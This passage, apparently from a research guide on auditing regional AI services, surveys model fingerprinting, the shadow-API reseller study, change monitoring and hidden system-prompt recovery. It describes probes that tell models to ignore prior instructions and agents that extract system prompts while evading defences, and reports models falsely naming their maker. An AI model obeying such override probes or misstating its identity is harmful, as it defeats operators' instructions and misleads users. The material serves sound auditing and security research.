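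Pressing the model for an answer doesn't help much either. *STEMMA* (2026) describes tests of whether models keep a consistent identity under adversarial questioning. Most of the models' false claims about their identity named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Indirect clues can mislead too. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists cases in which a model points users to another company's documentation or claims another model's abilities.

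A wrong name can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Pasquini and colleagues found that "Who created you?" worked better than similar questions because system prompts affected the answer less. They treated the answer, true or not, as one more behaviour to compare with those of known models.

### LLMmap

LLMmap introduced the active approach, in which the tester chooses questions, or probes, that will reveal the model. A good probe gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and settings. Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 questions and used a search procedure to select eight that worked well together. They considered harmful requests, moral questions, sentences that mix languages and questions about a model's training, among other types. Harmful requests are useful because each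 model tends to refuse in characteristic wording. Some probes also tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which reduces the influence of the hidden system prompt.

The tester sends the eight probes and passes the answers to a classifier. An existing language model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines the eight lists to predict which model gave the answers. To train this network, Pasquini and colleagues collected answers from each of the 42 models under 75 configurations, varying the system prompt and the sampling settings. Some configurations also added retrieved documents or asked the model to reason step by step. The researchers tested the network on system prompts that were not in its training data.

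LLMmap named the correct model 95.3 per cent of the time with all eight probes and about 90 per cent of the time with three. An open-set version stores a numerical signature for each model, so a tester can add new models without retraining the network. This version was right 91 per cent of the time for models used in training and 81 per cent for models added afterwards. The 81 per cent figure is more relevant to testers today, since most of the original 42 models are now old. A separate check for models with no stored signature was right just over 82 per cent of the time.

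Regional filters could cause LLMmap to misidentify a model. Pasquini and colleagues simulated a service that gave a fixed sentence in place of refusals and any answer that mentioned the model's name or maker, and LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. A country's policy layer could have a similar effect by blocking LLMmap's harmful probes. A tester might then get different model names in two countries where the service uses the same weights.

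### AdaptPrint

*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, August 2026) tries to avoid this problem by using ordinary questions. Li, Zhang and Meng found that one common safety filter rejected three of LLMmap's eight default probes and another rejected four. AdaptPrint uses a language model to write questions that suit the service, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. It then compares the service's answers with those of candidate models in three ways.

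In direct probing, every candidate answers the same question as the service. In continuation probing, the tester cuts the service's answer at three points, gives each candidate the text before each cut and compares what it writes next with what the service wrote. In follow-up probing, the service and the candidates receive the original question, the service's answer and a new question about it. The last two methods are meant to reduce the effect of the hidden system prompt by giving the candidates, which don't have that prompt, a long passage written under its influence.

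Each comparison gives equal weight to similarity of meaning and overlap in wording. The overlap is the number of short phrases the two answers share, divided by the number of distinct short phrases across both. The candidate with the highest total score is chosen as the match.

Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 target models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidate models. With three initial questions per service, it ranked the correct model first 80.6 per cent of the time and in the top five 92.1 per cent of the time. With one initial question, it ranked the correct model first in 56 to 66 per cent of cases. The strongest competing method, ZeroPrint from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), reached 48.1 per cent, and LLMmap reached 36.6 per cent.

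LLMmap did so much worse than in its original test partly because its reference answers all came from one general system prompt. When Li and colleagues added reference answers from the other system prompts and cut the candidates to 12, LLMmap's accuracy rose to 57.4 per cent and AdaptPrint's to 87.0 per cent. Published accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a service whose system prompt differs greatly from those used to collect the reference answers.

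AdaptPrint handled changes of system prompt fairly well, identifying at least eight of the 12 targets under every prompt. It also remained effective across six sampling settings, from temperature 0 to 0.9, though that test paired each of 12 models with only one system prompt. Differences in answer length were a bigger problem. If one answer has 100 distinct phrases, another has 300 and they share 80, the overlap is 80 out of 320 distinct phrases, or 25 per cent, even though the longer answer contains most of the shorter one's phrases. AdaptPrint often failed to recognize Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5, mainly because that model tends to write long answers. A regional instruction to keep answers brief could cause similar failures.

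An accuracy of 80.6 per cent is also too low for a single comparison between regions to be reliable. If two regions ran the same model and the errors were independent, a tester would misidentify the model in at least one region about 35 per cent of the time. Identical services would probably share some errors, but a tester should still repeat the procedure in both regions before reporting that the names differ. Repeating it is affordable, since Li and colleagues estimated the cost at about 4.4 US cents per service.

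AdaptPrint also assumes that one model answers throughout a session. If a router sends the first question to one model and the follow-up to another, the fingerprint will mix the two.

### The same weights on different machines

Rounding errors can make identical weights give different answers in two regions. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few digits. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026), the exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 processor returned about 0.99999994 and the newer H100 returned about 0.99999905. A language model performs so many calculations that these errors can occasionally change a word in its answer.

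A small Qwen model was asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. Running on an A100, it gave "no" a probability of 62 per cent. Running on an H100 with different software, it gave "yes" a probability of 56 per cent. At temperature zero, the first system would therefore answer "no" and the second "yes".

Rounding errors could also make a model answer a question about a disputed border differently in two regions. Repeating the question would not help, because each region would keep giving its own answer and the difference would look like a firm policy. A better test would rephrase the question several times and mix in neutral questions that are equally difficult for the model. Rounding errors should change answers about football roughly as often as answers about borders, and rephrasing should sometimes reverse the difference. A policy would be more likely to affect one subject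 and to produce the same difference after rephrasing.

Wimbauer and colleagues used these rounding errors to identify the machines running a model. They ran three small open-weights models on 30 systems. The systems used various combinations of three types of processor, four inference engines (the software that schedules requests and runs the model) and six versions of the code for attention, the step that relates each word to earlier ones. The prompts included yes-or-no questions whose two answers were almost equally likely, searches for a number in a long text, and requests to recall a rare string of characters or repeat a sentence 100 times. They trained a classifier to recognize each system by its pattern of answers.

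At temperature zero, the classifier identified the engine, attention code and processor correctly every time, and 113 prompts were enough for at least one of the models. Accuracy fell when words were chosen with some randomness. At temperatures between 0.3 and 0.9, with each prompt repeated 50 times, it averaged 76 to 80 per cent for the engine (guessing would give 25 per cent) and 58 to 78 per cent for the processor (guessing would give 33 per cent).

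For an open-weights model served in several regions, this method could provide direct evidence of an innocent cause. But the tester must know the model and have reference systems running it, which Wimbauer and colleagues consider infeasible for the proprietary systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The method also cannot easily distinguish new hardware from lightly altered weights, because fine-tuning can flip near-tied answers too.

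### The shadow API study

Some people receive a different model because they live where the developer does not sell the one they want. For example, OpenAI's API is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran, so unofficial resellers offer access there. *Real Money, Fake Models* calls their services shadow APIs. These services sell access to well-known models using the reseller's own credentials, bypass the developer's regional restrictions and do not document where they send requests.

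The researchers began with papers from two 2024 AI conferences and searched the published code for the addresses of such services. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated this until they found no new services. They identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up the study.

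Between September and December 2025, they audited three popular resellers, labelled A, E and H. They compared eight models from each, 24 endpoints in all, with the developers' official APIs. They identified the models using LLMmap with a library expanded to 60 models. The table shows the closest match for each endpoint. "Distant" means that the correct model was the closest match, but the average distance from its stored fingerprint was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

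| Model sold | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct, distant | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct, distant | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Correct, distant | Gemma-2-9B |
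| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83 per cent) failed the fingerprint check, and another three were distant. The researchers also tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, three of which secretly served another model. It wrongly flagged a genuine model 3 per cent of the time and missed a substitute 5 per cent of the time. At that false-alarm rate, fewer than one of 24 genuine endpoints would be expected to fail, so chance is unlikely to explain the eleven failures.

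The identities of the matched models are less certain than the failures. Seven of the 11 matches were to another model from the same developer. In two of those, Gemini 2.5 Flash was matched in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Google charges more for the newer model, so cost-cutting is not an obvious motive. The two DeepSeek-Reasoner failures may come from a setting, since the researchers describe DeepSeek-Reasoner as a thinking mode and DeepSeek-Chat as a non-thinking mode.

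The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B, a small open-weights model, is especially doubtful. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, which the researchers acknowledge is a much smaller gap than such a weak substitute should produce. The fingerprints also matched poorly, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 for the official GPT-5. Both endpoints differed from the official one under Model Equality Testing as well, so something had probably changed. But they could have been serving a stronger model missing from the library, or GPT-5 with altered settings.

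Accuracy fell most where the fingerprints matched. On MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing exams, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of the questions correctly, while accuracy through all three resellers was about 37 per cent. On a legal reasoning test, the resellers scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower than the official model. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have served the real model but disabled or sharply reduced its thinking budget, the amount of reasoning it is allowed to do before answering. They did not confirm this, and cut-off inputs or hidden prompt changes are also possible explanations.

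Differences in accuracy, safety, response time or the distribution of answers show that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service, but they do not show which model is behind it or why it differs. The researchers therefore report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they treat the match as support rather than proof. They call a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but draw no conclusion about the reseller's intent.

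The same distinction applies in a regional audit. If a chatbot gives worse medical answers in one country, this shows a difference in the service, but the tester needs other evidence to say that the model's weights are different. The tester should also confirm that the endpoint is official before blaming the developer, since a reseller could have caused the difference.

Regional auditors may also face a higher proportion of false alarms. Suppose 2 of 100 official regional endpoints serve a different model. With the error rates from the controlled test, LLMmap would correctly flag about two endpoints and mistakenly flag about three others.

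### Fine-tuned regional versions

A developer's private regional version would normally be missing from every fingerprint library. If it is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the global model, the closest match will probably be the global model. The tester would then correctly identify where the regional version came from, but could wrongly conclude that the developer had not changed it.

Many fingerprinting methods are designed to produce this match, because their main purpose is to help developers detect unauthorized copies, even if the copier has fine-tuned or otherwise modified them. The method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) is meant to recognize a model after further training or rounding of its weights, and it did so with almost no false positives in tests on about 700 suspect models. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a method that alters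 each question slightly and compares how two models' answers change, also to determine whether one model derives from the other. A regional auditor, however, needs a fingerprint that changes when a model is fine-tuned.

Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on code and mathematics and the other on medicine. Neither version was among the candidates. AdaptPrint ranked the parent model first in eight of 12 combinations of model and sampling settings. They count these eight as successes because they wanted to trace the models to their source. An auditor looking for regional versions would have missed the change in those eight cases and identified the wrong model in the other four.

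An option to answer "none of these" would not necessarily help detect a regional version. AdaptPrint accepts its best match if the score is far enough ahead of the runner-up, and a margin of about 0.01 worked well in tests. If a regional version scored 0.62 against its parent and 0.55 against the next candidate, AdaptPrint would accept the parent because the margin is 0.07. The match is likely to be more confident when the fine-tuning is lighter.

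The distance from the stored fingerprint might serve as a warning, but it varies a lot. In the shadow API study, the official GPT-5-mini had an average distance of 14.57 with a standard deviation of 3.82. The threshold of 1.25 times the average is about 18.2, so a measurement one standard deviation above average would exceed it. Small changes to the weights could easily go undetected because of this variation.

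Fingerprinting can recognize a fine-tuned model when the library includes it. One of the 42 models in LLMmap's original test was Smaug, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B. LLMmap's classifier had trained on examples of both models. It identified Smaug about 92 per cent of the time and Llama 3 70B about 85 per cent of the time. Most of the errors for Llama 3 70B involved closely related models such as Smaug.

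A regional auditor could build a library from the regions themselves, storing separate signatures for Dubai and Boston under the same model name. If new answers from Dubai repeatedly matched the Dubai signature better than the Boston one, the two services would probably differ. But this method compares two samples, and a test designed for that might work better. Fingerprints are more useful for larger differences. For example, they could help check whether ChatGPT workspaces in the UAE really run GPT-5.2, provided the library contains that model.

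### Watermarks in reasoning summaries

A cooperative developer could add a fingerprint deliberately. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose placing one in the reasoning summary, the short account of a model's thinking that some services show beside the answer. In their system, SUMMARK, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to choose a different set of words for each registered model, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries.

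To check a summary, the auditor counts the words that belong to the claimed model's set and adjusts for length:

Z = (observed count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation

The auditor compares Z with a threshold chosen to limit false alarms, and can also calculate Z for every registered model to find the best match. The test needs only the summary, the claimed name and the key. Zhang and colleagues report that it reliably detects a switch to a different model family or size, but is less reliable if someone substantially rewrites the summary.

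SUMMARK in its present form would be poor at detecting regional tuning. It defines a model's identity as its family and size, which a fine-tuned regional version shares with its parent. It also verifies only the summary, so a company could pass verification by writing the answer with a regional model and the summary with the registered one.

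## Monitoring an endpoint for unannounced changes

The tests and fingerprints described so far compare services at a single moment. If a company updates its servers in Dubai a week before those in Boston, a comparison during that week will find a real difference, and the tester could mistake the staggered update for a regional policy. To rule this out, the tester has to follow both regions for weeks, which is only practical if each measurement is cheap.

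Updates can reach users at different times. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chatbot configurations by asking the same questions about American policy twice a day for 30 days in the ordinary consumer apps. Mistral began moving accounts to a redesigned service in phases on 14 September 2026, and Vasilyev's account switched on 27 September. The chatbot's comments became three to four times longer, and its stated confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale. A renamed menu option was almost the only visible sign of the change. If two testers in different countries had been switched a week apart, they would have found a large, consistent difference between the countries that week, even though no regional policy caused it.

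Other changes were temporary. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its training cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its comments were about 16 per cent longer. It returned to normal for one day in the middle of this period and again afterwards, except for one later day when it gave both dates.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0 per cent of the time in March and 51.1 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

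Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, 2023) replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability. The first version of the study tested only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so neither could really tell primes from composites. The revised study includes composites and still shows the drop, but more than half of all composites in its range are even and therefore easy to recognize, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors.

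A regional tester could make the same mistake if every question has the same correct answer, because a change in which answer the model tends to give will look like a change in its ability. Chen and colleagues also had an easier task than a regional tester would, because OpenAI had publicly dated the two versions. Finding an unannounced change requires continuous testing.

### Log-probability tracking

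Continuous testing with ordinary benchmarks is expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes that project and presents a much cheaper method. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely first tokens. Fine-tuning should shift these probabilities even though the prompt is unrelated to the training examples.

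The difficulty is that the numbers also vary between identical requests, because servers handle requests in batches of varying size and on different processors, which changes the rounding errors. The tester therefore collects several responses from each of two periods, averages the log probability of each token and calculates

S = (1/n) Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

where a(i) and b(i) are the averages for token i in the two periods and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. If a response does not list one of these tokens, the tester gives it the lowest value in that response, since its true value cannot be higher. Suppose three tokens average −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 in one week and −0.5, −1.3 and −3.3 in the next. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. A permutation test then gives the p-value, as in Model Equality Testing.

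To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 slightly altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five small open-weights models, for 290 versions in all. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and would cost $0.14 for a year of hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices. A set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332, while Model Equality Testing scored 0.670 and would cost $146.

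Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. It and the other methods were much less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. However, LoRA also changed the weights far less. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA changed them about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. A company that used LoRA for a regional version would presumably train on many more examples, which should make the change easier to detect.

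Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weights models and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many changes the strict rule missed.

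The rate is about 0.9 changes per endpoint per year. Consumer apps may change much more often, since Vasilyev identified three changes in a month while following only four models. Testers cannot use log probabilities to monitor those apps because the apps do not normally show them. Only 23 per cent of the reachable API endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

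### A method that needs only the returned tokens

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for log probabilities by choosing the prompts more carefully. They look for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest. If a model gives two tokens the raw scores z₁ and z₂, the odds of the first over the second at temperature T are

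e^((z₁ − z₂)/T)

A gap of 0.01 between two tokens' scores gives odds of about 1.01 to 1 at a temperature of 1, but about 22,000 to 1 at a temperature of 0.001. At very low temperatures, a tiny change to the weights can therefore turn an even split into the same answer almost every time. If one token is already well ahead, a low temperature hides small changes because the model will still choose that token.

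In the first stage, the tester sends thousands of very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature available. Any prompt whose first output token varies across the three tries is a border input. Three tries reveal an even tie between two tokens 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two tries. The tester then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record how often each token appears. In the second stage, the tester sends five border inputs three times each, and repeats this for as long as the monitoring lasts.

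The simplest rule is to report a change whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. This rule almost never misses a broken tie, because 50 reference answers are virtually certain to include both tokens. But it raises a false alarm whenever all the new answers to an unchanged, evenly tied prompt are the same, which happens a quarter of the time with three new answers. With ten, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.2 per cent.

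In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead measured how far each token's share had moved and averaged this over the five prompts. When two tokens are evenly tied, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. If nothing has changed, all five prompts will give three identical answers only about once in 1,000 tests. On an expanded TinyChange, the method scored 0.90 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. The next best method that used only text scored 0.61 at that price.

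The researchers found border inputs on 73 to 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they included models that had to reason before answering. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a changelog entry from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The change was documented, but a customer who kept using the old name could easily have missed it.

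### Following two regions for several weeks

Border inputs are better for comparing a region with its own past than with other regions, because a change of hardware alone can break a tie. The researchers found 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint, but none on Amazon's after nearly 15,000 requests. A prompt that produces a tie in Boston but not in Dubai is therefore weak evidence of a regional version.

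Interleaving the requests would combine both kinds of comparison. Every few hours, the tester sends two batches of the same requests to Dubai and two to Boston, mixing the requests in random order so that all four batches finish within minutes. The two Dubai batches show how much answers vary by chance, and comparing today's batches with yesterday's shows whether Dubai has changed. The tester should spread the sessions over the day because server load affects rounding errors, and mid-afternoon in Dubai is early morning in Boston.

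The repeated batches must vary in every way that the regional comparison does. Vasilyev's two daily runs used the same question order, but that order changed every day. Every chatbot's answers differed more between consecutive days than within a day, most likely because of the change in order. A tester who used one order in Dubai and another in Boston could mistake the same effect for a regional difference.

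Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a second kind of control, in which the researcher makes changes of known size and checks that the test detects them. In a regional audit, the tester could add a short instruction to some of the Boston requests. If the test missed this change, finding no difference between Dubai and Boston would be weak evidence that both cities get the same version.

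Suppose a tester tracks the average log probability of one token for four weeks, and two batches from the same region rarely differ by more than 0.04. An update reaches Dubai at the start of week 2. The table shows what happens if Boston does or does not get the same update a week later.

| Week | Dubai | Boston, updated in week 3 | Gap | Boston, not updated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.02 | 0.02 | −1.02 | 0.02 |
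| 2 | −1.61 | −0.99 | 0.62 | −0.99 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −1.60 | −1.58 | 0.02 | −1.01 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −1.59 | −1.61 | 0.02 | −1.00 | 0.59 |

A comparison in week 2 gives a gap of 0.62 in both cases. Pooling the whole month does not solve the problem either. With the staggered update, Dubai averages −1.45 and Boston −1.30, a gap of 0.15 that is well above the noise even though the regions matched in three of the four weeks. The tester has to compare the regions week by week and check that Boston's new values match Dubai's. If Boston had moved to −1.30 instead, both regions would have changed but would still differ.

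Requests in one batch may all reach the same server, so it is safer to count batches than individual requests. With only four batches, one session cannot give a p-value below 1/3, as in the toy case with four answers. But if the gap between Dubai and Boston is larger than under either other pairing of the batches in each of seven independent sessions, the probability of that result by chance alone is about 1 in 2,200.

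Daily checks raise the same false-alarm problem as testing many separate questions. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with e-values, which add up evidence in a way that lets the tester check the results as often as necessary. If nothing has changed, the running total has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. In controlled trials with hourly tests, the paper's system detected a new model or a rounded version at the next test, but took 18 tests to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

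No fixed waiting period can prove that a difference between regions is a policy rather than a delayed update. Mistral's migration took at least 13 days to reach Vasilyev's account, and a company could leave one region on an old version for months. In the last column of the table, Boston may still be waiting for the update. Checking other regions would help. If Paris and Tokyo now return Dubai's values, Boston is probably late, but if they still match Boston, Dubai is the exception. Saved answers help too, because a region that matches what another region returned a month ago is probably running the older version.

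Some updates reach only part of a region's traffic at first. Miao and colleagues extended their test to estimate what share of an endpoint's answers comes from a second model, if the tester has reference answers from both. If the new version's share in Dubai rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent over a week, the change is probably a rollout. They tried the estimate only in simulations and assumed that the share does not depend on the question, which would be false if a rule redirected only political questions.

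### What a detected change leaves unknown

An alarm does not show which layer changed. When Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In one change that log-probability tracking found, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. New weights or an edited system prompt could also have set off either alarm.

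The absence of an alarm is also only limited evidence that nothing has changed. TinyChange alters only the weights, so its scores do not measure how well either method detects a new system prompt. Neither method's prompts would trigger a filter that acts only on certain names. The monitored endpoint may also bypass the layer that changed. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with a modified system prompt on the social network X, and a tester monitoring only xAI's API could have missed them.

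Detecting a change does not show whether it affects any answer that matters. The change in Claude Sonnet 5 lengthened its comments but hardly moved its scores for presidential actions. On five days in the same month, Claude Opus 5's judgments became markedly more neutral, but the length of its comments and its stated training cutoff stayed the same, so a tester who tracked only style would have missed the change.

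Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 favoured graduates of elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations in September 2025 and by 0.37 a year later. A repeat after five more weeks gave 0.38, so the yearly change was much larger than the short-term variation. A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change (p = 0.005), but no single effect had changed significantly under the strictest test. Facchini could not tell from the answers whether OpenAI had replaced the model or changed how it was served.

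A regional tester should therefore run a small set of politically sensitive questions alongside the cheap monitor from the first day, because the old version may be gone by the time the monitor detects a change. Scoring each subject separately is better, because Kaplan found that a single overall score missed changes concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. Kaplan also recommends stating how large a change could have gone unnoticed. For example, if a chatbot refuses none of 100 independent requests about an election, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

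## Recovering and inferring hidden system prompts

When a model keeps giving different answers in two regions, an altered system prompt is one of the likelier causes, because an operator can edit it in minutes. The most direct evidence would be the prompt's text. A tester can ask the model to repeat its instructions, or collect ordinary answers and work backwards to a prompt that would explain them. A tester who already suspects a particular prompt can use a statistical test to check whether the service behaves as if it were using that prompt.

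None of these methods is reliable without an independent check. A language model asked for its instructions can write a convincing system prompt even if it has none.

### Text that the model repeats

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, developed a way to tell real prompts from invented ones. They gave 11 models prompts whose text they knew, then asked each model in many different ways to disclose its prompt. They reasoned that an invented prompt would change between attempts, while a real one would recur. They trained a small model to compare the attempts and estimate how much of the real prompt each recovered text contained. When its confidence was at least 90 per cent, the recovery was successful more than 90 per cent of the time for most of the 11 models.

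One study of prompt extraction used two standards for success. The looser standard required the extracted text to contain 90 per cent of the prompt's tokens in the right order, so a 1,000-token prompt could be missing 100 tokens, more than enough for a rule about one country. The stricter standard required every sentence to appear word for word. Extraction from the largest Llama 2 model succeeded for 95.2 per cent of prompts by the looser standard but only 59.6 per cent by the stricter one. Some of that gap comes from trivial differences such as capital letters, but an auditor looking for regional rules cannot assume that all of it does.

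They also recovered a prompt from Anthropic's Claude 3 and could compare it with a public version. The recovered text gave the date as 13 March 2024, while the public version was from 4 March. Even a perfect recovery will differ from the public version wherever software fills in a value for each conversation.

### How the JustAsk study checked its results

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an AI agent, JustAsk, that tries different ways of asking and learns which ones work on each model. In January 2026 they used it on 41 commercial models through OpenRouter. To compare recovered texts, they converted each one to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity:

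similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, and identical texts score 1. The researchers measured how well responses agreed across repeated requests of the same kind and across requests of different kinds. They counted a recovery as successful if the average of the two scores was at least 0.7, and all 41 models met that threshold.

Only one of the 41 models, Grok, returned actual prompt text. About 29 per cent of the recoveries contained detailed rules, and 68 per cent contained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. Most chatbots would probably describe themselves that way without any system prompt. Some of the models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal, since developers usually let API customers write their own instructions.

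A model's answers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one, however the researchers asked. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement rather than accuracy, so the comparisons with known prompts are more informative.

| Service | Where the real prompt came from | Similarity |
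|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI's published prompt | 0.89 |
| Part of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent | Its software package | 0.94 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's programming tool | Its source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming tool | Its source code | 0.67 |

The recovered Grok text included xAI's principle of "maximal truthfulness" and details of its subscription. The two Claude Code texts contained the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. These are good matches, but the same method did much worse on Codex.

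In experiments with known prompts, agreement and accuracy rose together as conversations went on, with a correlation of 0.94. Agreement is therefore a reasonable guide to accuracy when a prompt exists. A tester could measure how much agreement a model can produce without a prompt by running the whole procedure with an empty system prompt.

### Why a similarity of 0.89 can miss a regional rule

Suppose a prompt has 50 sentences and its embedding is the sum of 50 vectors, one per sentence, of equal length and at right angles to each other. A text that omits one sentence and copies the other 49 exactly would have a similarity to the prompt of √(49/50), or about 0.99. Real embeddings are more complicated, and the omission would lower the similarity even less if the missing sentence resembled the others. The recovered Grok prompt fell 0.11 short of a perfect score, so it could easily have lacked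 a sentence that applied in only one country.

A text can score high even when it means the opposite of the original prompt. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that instructs an agent to open a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarize them. A text instructing the agent to refuse these tasks scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared words in the same order, and 97 on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words. A text with the correct instructions in a different format scored 27 and 87. Zheng and colleagues used a different measure, but no single score for a whole prompt can safely establish that two countries have the same one. The auditor has to line up the texts and read every sentence that appears in only one of them.

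### Long prompts and hidden reasoning

Li and colleagues also tested recovery on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest, at about 100 tokens, only gave the model a role to play. The second and third levels added output formats, tools and multi-step procedures, reaching about 500 tokens, and the fourth added defences against extraction. The fifth consisted of prompts from real commercial services, some around 4,000 tokens long. An existing extraction method did gradually worse on all five accuracy measures as the level rose. Because length, structure and defences increased together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

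Recovery also got worse when the researchers hid the model's reasoning and tool calls and returned only the final answer, as many agents do. Li and colleagues' method was about 12 per cent more accurate than earlier ones, but it starts from a template of the parts a system prompt normally has. A model might fill an expected safety section with plausible rules that are not in its prompt, so a regional auditor would need to check that section especially carefully.

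The prompts that matter most in a regional audit may be among the hardest to recover because they are long. Claude Code's main prompt alone had 6,973 tokens in the version Zheng and colleagues recovered. Differences in length can also make comparisons between regions misleading. If an app offers more tools in Boston than in Dubai, its Boston prompt will probably be longer and the recovered text less complete. A rule that appears only in the recovered Dubai text may also be in the Boston prompt but missing from the text recovered there.

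### Reconstruction from ordinary answers

A tester can infer a hidden system prompt from a model's answers without asking about it. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a model called output2prompt on known prompts and the answers they produced, so that it could predict a prompt from up to 64 answers. The questions used to collect these answers look like an ordinary user's, so defences that look for suspicious requests do not block them.

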